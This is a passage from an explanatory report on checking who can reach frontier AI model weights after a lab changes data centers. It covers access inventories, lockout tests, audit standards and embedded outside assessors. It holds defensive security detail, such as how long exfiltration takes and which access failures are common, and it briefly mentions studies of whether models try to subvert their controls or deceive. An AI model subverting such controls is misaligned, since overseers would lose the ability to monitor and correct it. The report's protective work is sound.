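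For each copy, the checker then lists every account, badge and remote support connection that reaches it. A login shared by twelve technicians counts as twelve entries. No single system records all of this access. The identity system covers ordinary logins, the badge system covers doors, and the firewall rules show which outside connections the site allows. The small always-on computer in each server may have its own accounts, which the identity system doesn't show. NIST warns in its July 2026 draft that some of these computers have flaws that leak passwords or give an outsider full remote access. The checker also lists everyone who could grant themselves access, such as the badge system's administrators.

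The next step is to compare this list with the one from before the move. Anyone only on the old list has left, and anyone only on the new one has joined. The checker should match people, not accounts or employers. Suppose the old list has 1,000 of the operator's people and the new one has 500 names. If 100 technicians are on both lists because the lab hired them from the operator, only 900 people have left, and 400 have joined. A lab that never made the first list, or lost it as the NSA did, may be able to rebuild it from the operator's old badge and login records, but it should ask for those records before the contract ends.

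Then someone has to test whether the people who left are shut out. With the operator's agreement, a tester can try old logins and badges, connect from the operator's offices, ask its support desk to restart a server, and try to send out a harmless file as large as the weights. A script can usually try every old account, whereas a sample can easily miss the ones that still work. If 10 of 1,000 old accounts still work, a random sample of 50 has only a 40 percent chance of including one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 97 percent chance.

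New hardware needs testing too. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the chips reject unsigned code and block the rest of the server from accessing their memory.

Finally, the lab has to repeat the checks. NIST considers snapshot audits inadequate for AI data centers because models and storage change so often, and calls for automatic, real-time logging. The Foundation for American Innovation cautions that monitoring methods from ordinary company networks may not work at the speed of an AI cluster. This is a serious problem for inspecting traffic between chips, but much less so for tracking logins and badge swipes, which are few by comparison.

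The limit on outbound data gives a rough guide to how often to check for unauthorized accounts. At 1 megabit a second, a thief needs about nine days to send out a copy of a one-terabyte model shrunk to a tenth of its size. If someone opens an unauthorized account at a random time, a quarterly check finds it after about 45 days on average, when the copy could already be gone. A weekly check finds it within seven days, before the thief could finish sending the copy.

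### Common failures and how they show

| Failure | How it shows | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency accounts left open | A password older than the move | Log in with the account and see whether anyone responds |
| A hardware maker's support link | Regular connections to the maker; a firewall rule that nobody can explain | Block the link and see what stops working |
| Contractors badged as staff | More staff badges than people on the payroll | Match every badge to the payroll and to contractors' rosters |
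| Building controls reachable from outside | Cooling or door systems that accept logins from a vendor's office | Scan the site's network addresses from outside |
| Temporary exceptions that stay | No end date, or repeated renewals | Ask the person named on each exception why they still need it |

Emergency accounts exist so that administrators can get in when the identity system fails, and they often bypass the usual checks. A former administrator who remembers the password may keep more access than current staff have. The lab can't simply delete these accounts, but it can change the passwords on the day of the move and after every use, and split each one between two people.

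Support links look like routine maintenance because hardware makers use them to spot failing parts early. Some of these links run over the management network. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS based on input from 21 experts, lists management networks as one way a thief could send weights out of a data center.

Contractors with staff badges may be able to enter rooms without an escort, and they make the number of outsiders at the site look smaller than it is. To find them, the lab needs the contracting company's own roster. OpenAI's *supplier security measures* require suppliers to verify the identity of their employees and temporary workers, let OpenAI run its own checks at any time, and provide information it reasonably requests for those checks. A lab could use similar terms to get the roster. OpenAI's *professional services security measures* also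 require subcontractors on that work to keep an accurate inventory of the systems they use.

Someone who takes over a building's door system can let a thief in and may be able to erase the record of the visit, even though building controls can't read a server's memory. The companies that service these controls often want to log in remotely. In 2013, thieves used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to get into the network of the American retailer Target, and took about 40 million payment card numbers.

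Temporary exceptions cause trouble because each has a good reason at the start. If a site grants ten a month and one in ten outlasts its purpose, it will have 24 forgotten exceptions after two years.

### Narrowing access within the lab

The same checks cover the lab's own researchers, who may pose most of the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company limited their access at the time. Employees requested access to internal systems through AccessManager, a service OpenAI had built. They searched for what they needed, and GPT-4 suggested a role that would give access to it, because people who can't find a specific role tend to ask for a broad one. Under OpenAI's policies, the people responsible for the resource then decided whether to approve the request. For storage that held model weights, more than one person had to approve,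 and the permission lapsed after a set period unless someone renewed it.

How long a permission lasts can matter as much as how it is approved. The number of people with access is roughly the number approved each month multiplied by the number of months each permission lasts. If a lab approves 20 people a month and removes them after two years, 480 people have access at any time. If permissions last one month, 20 people do, plus those who renew. Approvers can undo most of that reduction by granting renewals automatically, so a checker should look at how many requests they refuse. If they have approved 500 in a row, many within seconds, the second signature probably adds little protection.

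AccessManager controlled access by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's research machines ran in Microsoft's cloud and used Microsoft's identity system, so a Microsoft administrator who could create or alter identities might not have needed approval through AccessManager. OpenAI also allowed exceptions, with compensating safeguards, because research sometimes required quick changes.

Anthropic also requires a second employee's approval. Neither company has published how many people hold such permissions, so outsiders can't tell whether the rules have narrowed access.

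### Who checks a lab that runs its own site

A cloud operator's customers can ask to see its audits. In the United States, the usual audit is SOC 2, in which an independent accounting firm examines the operator's controls, often over several months. Operators that want government work also need official authorization, such as Impact Level 6. These audits can miss a lot. Microsoft's cloud went through many of them while the signing key that hackers used in 2023 was years overdue for retirement. Still, audits give someone outside the company a reason and a right to inspect its controls.

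A lab that runs its own site may have nobody in that position. Its business customers ask for audits, but mostly of how it handles their data, and they have little reason to care who can copy the weights.

American intelligence agencies have an official who certifies that a secure room meets the rules. In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues give that job to the lab's own security chief or the site's security manager, though they leave open whether this gives as much assurance as government certification. A security chief may know the site better than an outside inspector, but may also have designed its controls and promised the board an opening date. A site manager would be certifying their own work. The lab could reduce this conflict of interest by hiring an outside auditor, but the auditor would need a standard to audit against.

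No suitable standard exists yet. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used ones, including SOC 2, the international standard ISO 27001 and several from NIST, with the needs of a data center that trains frontier models and has one owner and one tenant, which is close to what a lab would own and run itself. It found that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, but were not designed for AI training. For example, they don't treat weights and checkpoints as a separate kind of asset, and they assume inspection points that don't exist in the networks between AI chips. As a result, labs and operators either treat an AI site like any other data center or improvise their own rules.

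Until a better standard exists, the Foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where an AI cluster needs different controls. It wants labs to put the management plane in the most protected category of network, isolate it, and vet the companies that provide firmware. An auditor could ask about each of these measures, such as who can log in to the management plane and from where.

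NIST's draft recommends continuously checking the identity of every user, device and program, even inside the network. It also recommends confidential computing and requiring a person's final approval for actions with serious consequences. Data center builders would include continuous monitoring and compliance checks from the start, an approach the draft calls "verification-by-design". A lab could then show an auditor records from every day since the site opened, as well as its state on the day of the visit.

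But the draft covers only the computing environment. NIST leaves the site's perimeter, the building, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. Guards, facility engineers and suppliers work in or supply those areas, so a lab could follow the draft completely and still not know whether its move had reduced the number of outsiders with physical access. NIST accepted comments until September 25, 2026, and intends the draft as groundwork for later guidelines. IAPS proposes a standard for the whole data center that begins with current best practice and adds protection against capable states in later phases. Labs could use it to prove their security to customers, investors and insurers.

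### Whether embedded assessors may inspect sites

Outside assessors now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they mostly study how models behave. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as part of a commitment to outside assessment of its models and "safety practices". Those practices could include data center security, but the main subject so far has been how far AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out of an assessment of that question, for which Anthropic shared extensive private data and kept the right to redact it.

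OpenAI signed up four assessors in November 2026 to examine model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what the assessors may see. The list includes saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, but not data centers. One of the four assessors, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

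Another of the four, Transluce, has published terms that are narrower still. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing tests for problems such as deception. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it, and Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Transluce is allowed to publish which requests OpenAI declined. An assessor with that right could ask to see a site's access list and report a refusal, so the public would at least know that nobody outside had checked the list.

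A lab willing to open a leased site to inspectors might still need permission from the landlord or operator, so it would have to secure inspection rights in the lease.

An inspector is also one more party to trust. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Checking who can reach the weights doesn't require access to the weights, so it is less risky than many model evaluations. But the inspector does need the access list, which a thief could use to decide whom to recruit. A lab could have the inspector read the list on a lab computer on site and leave with only the counts and a description of any failures.
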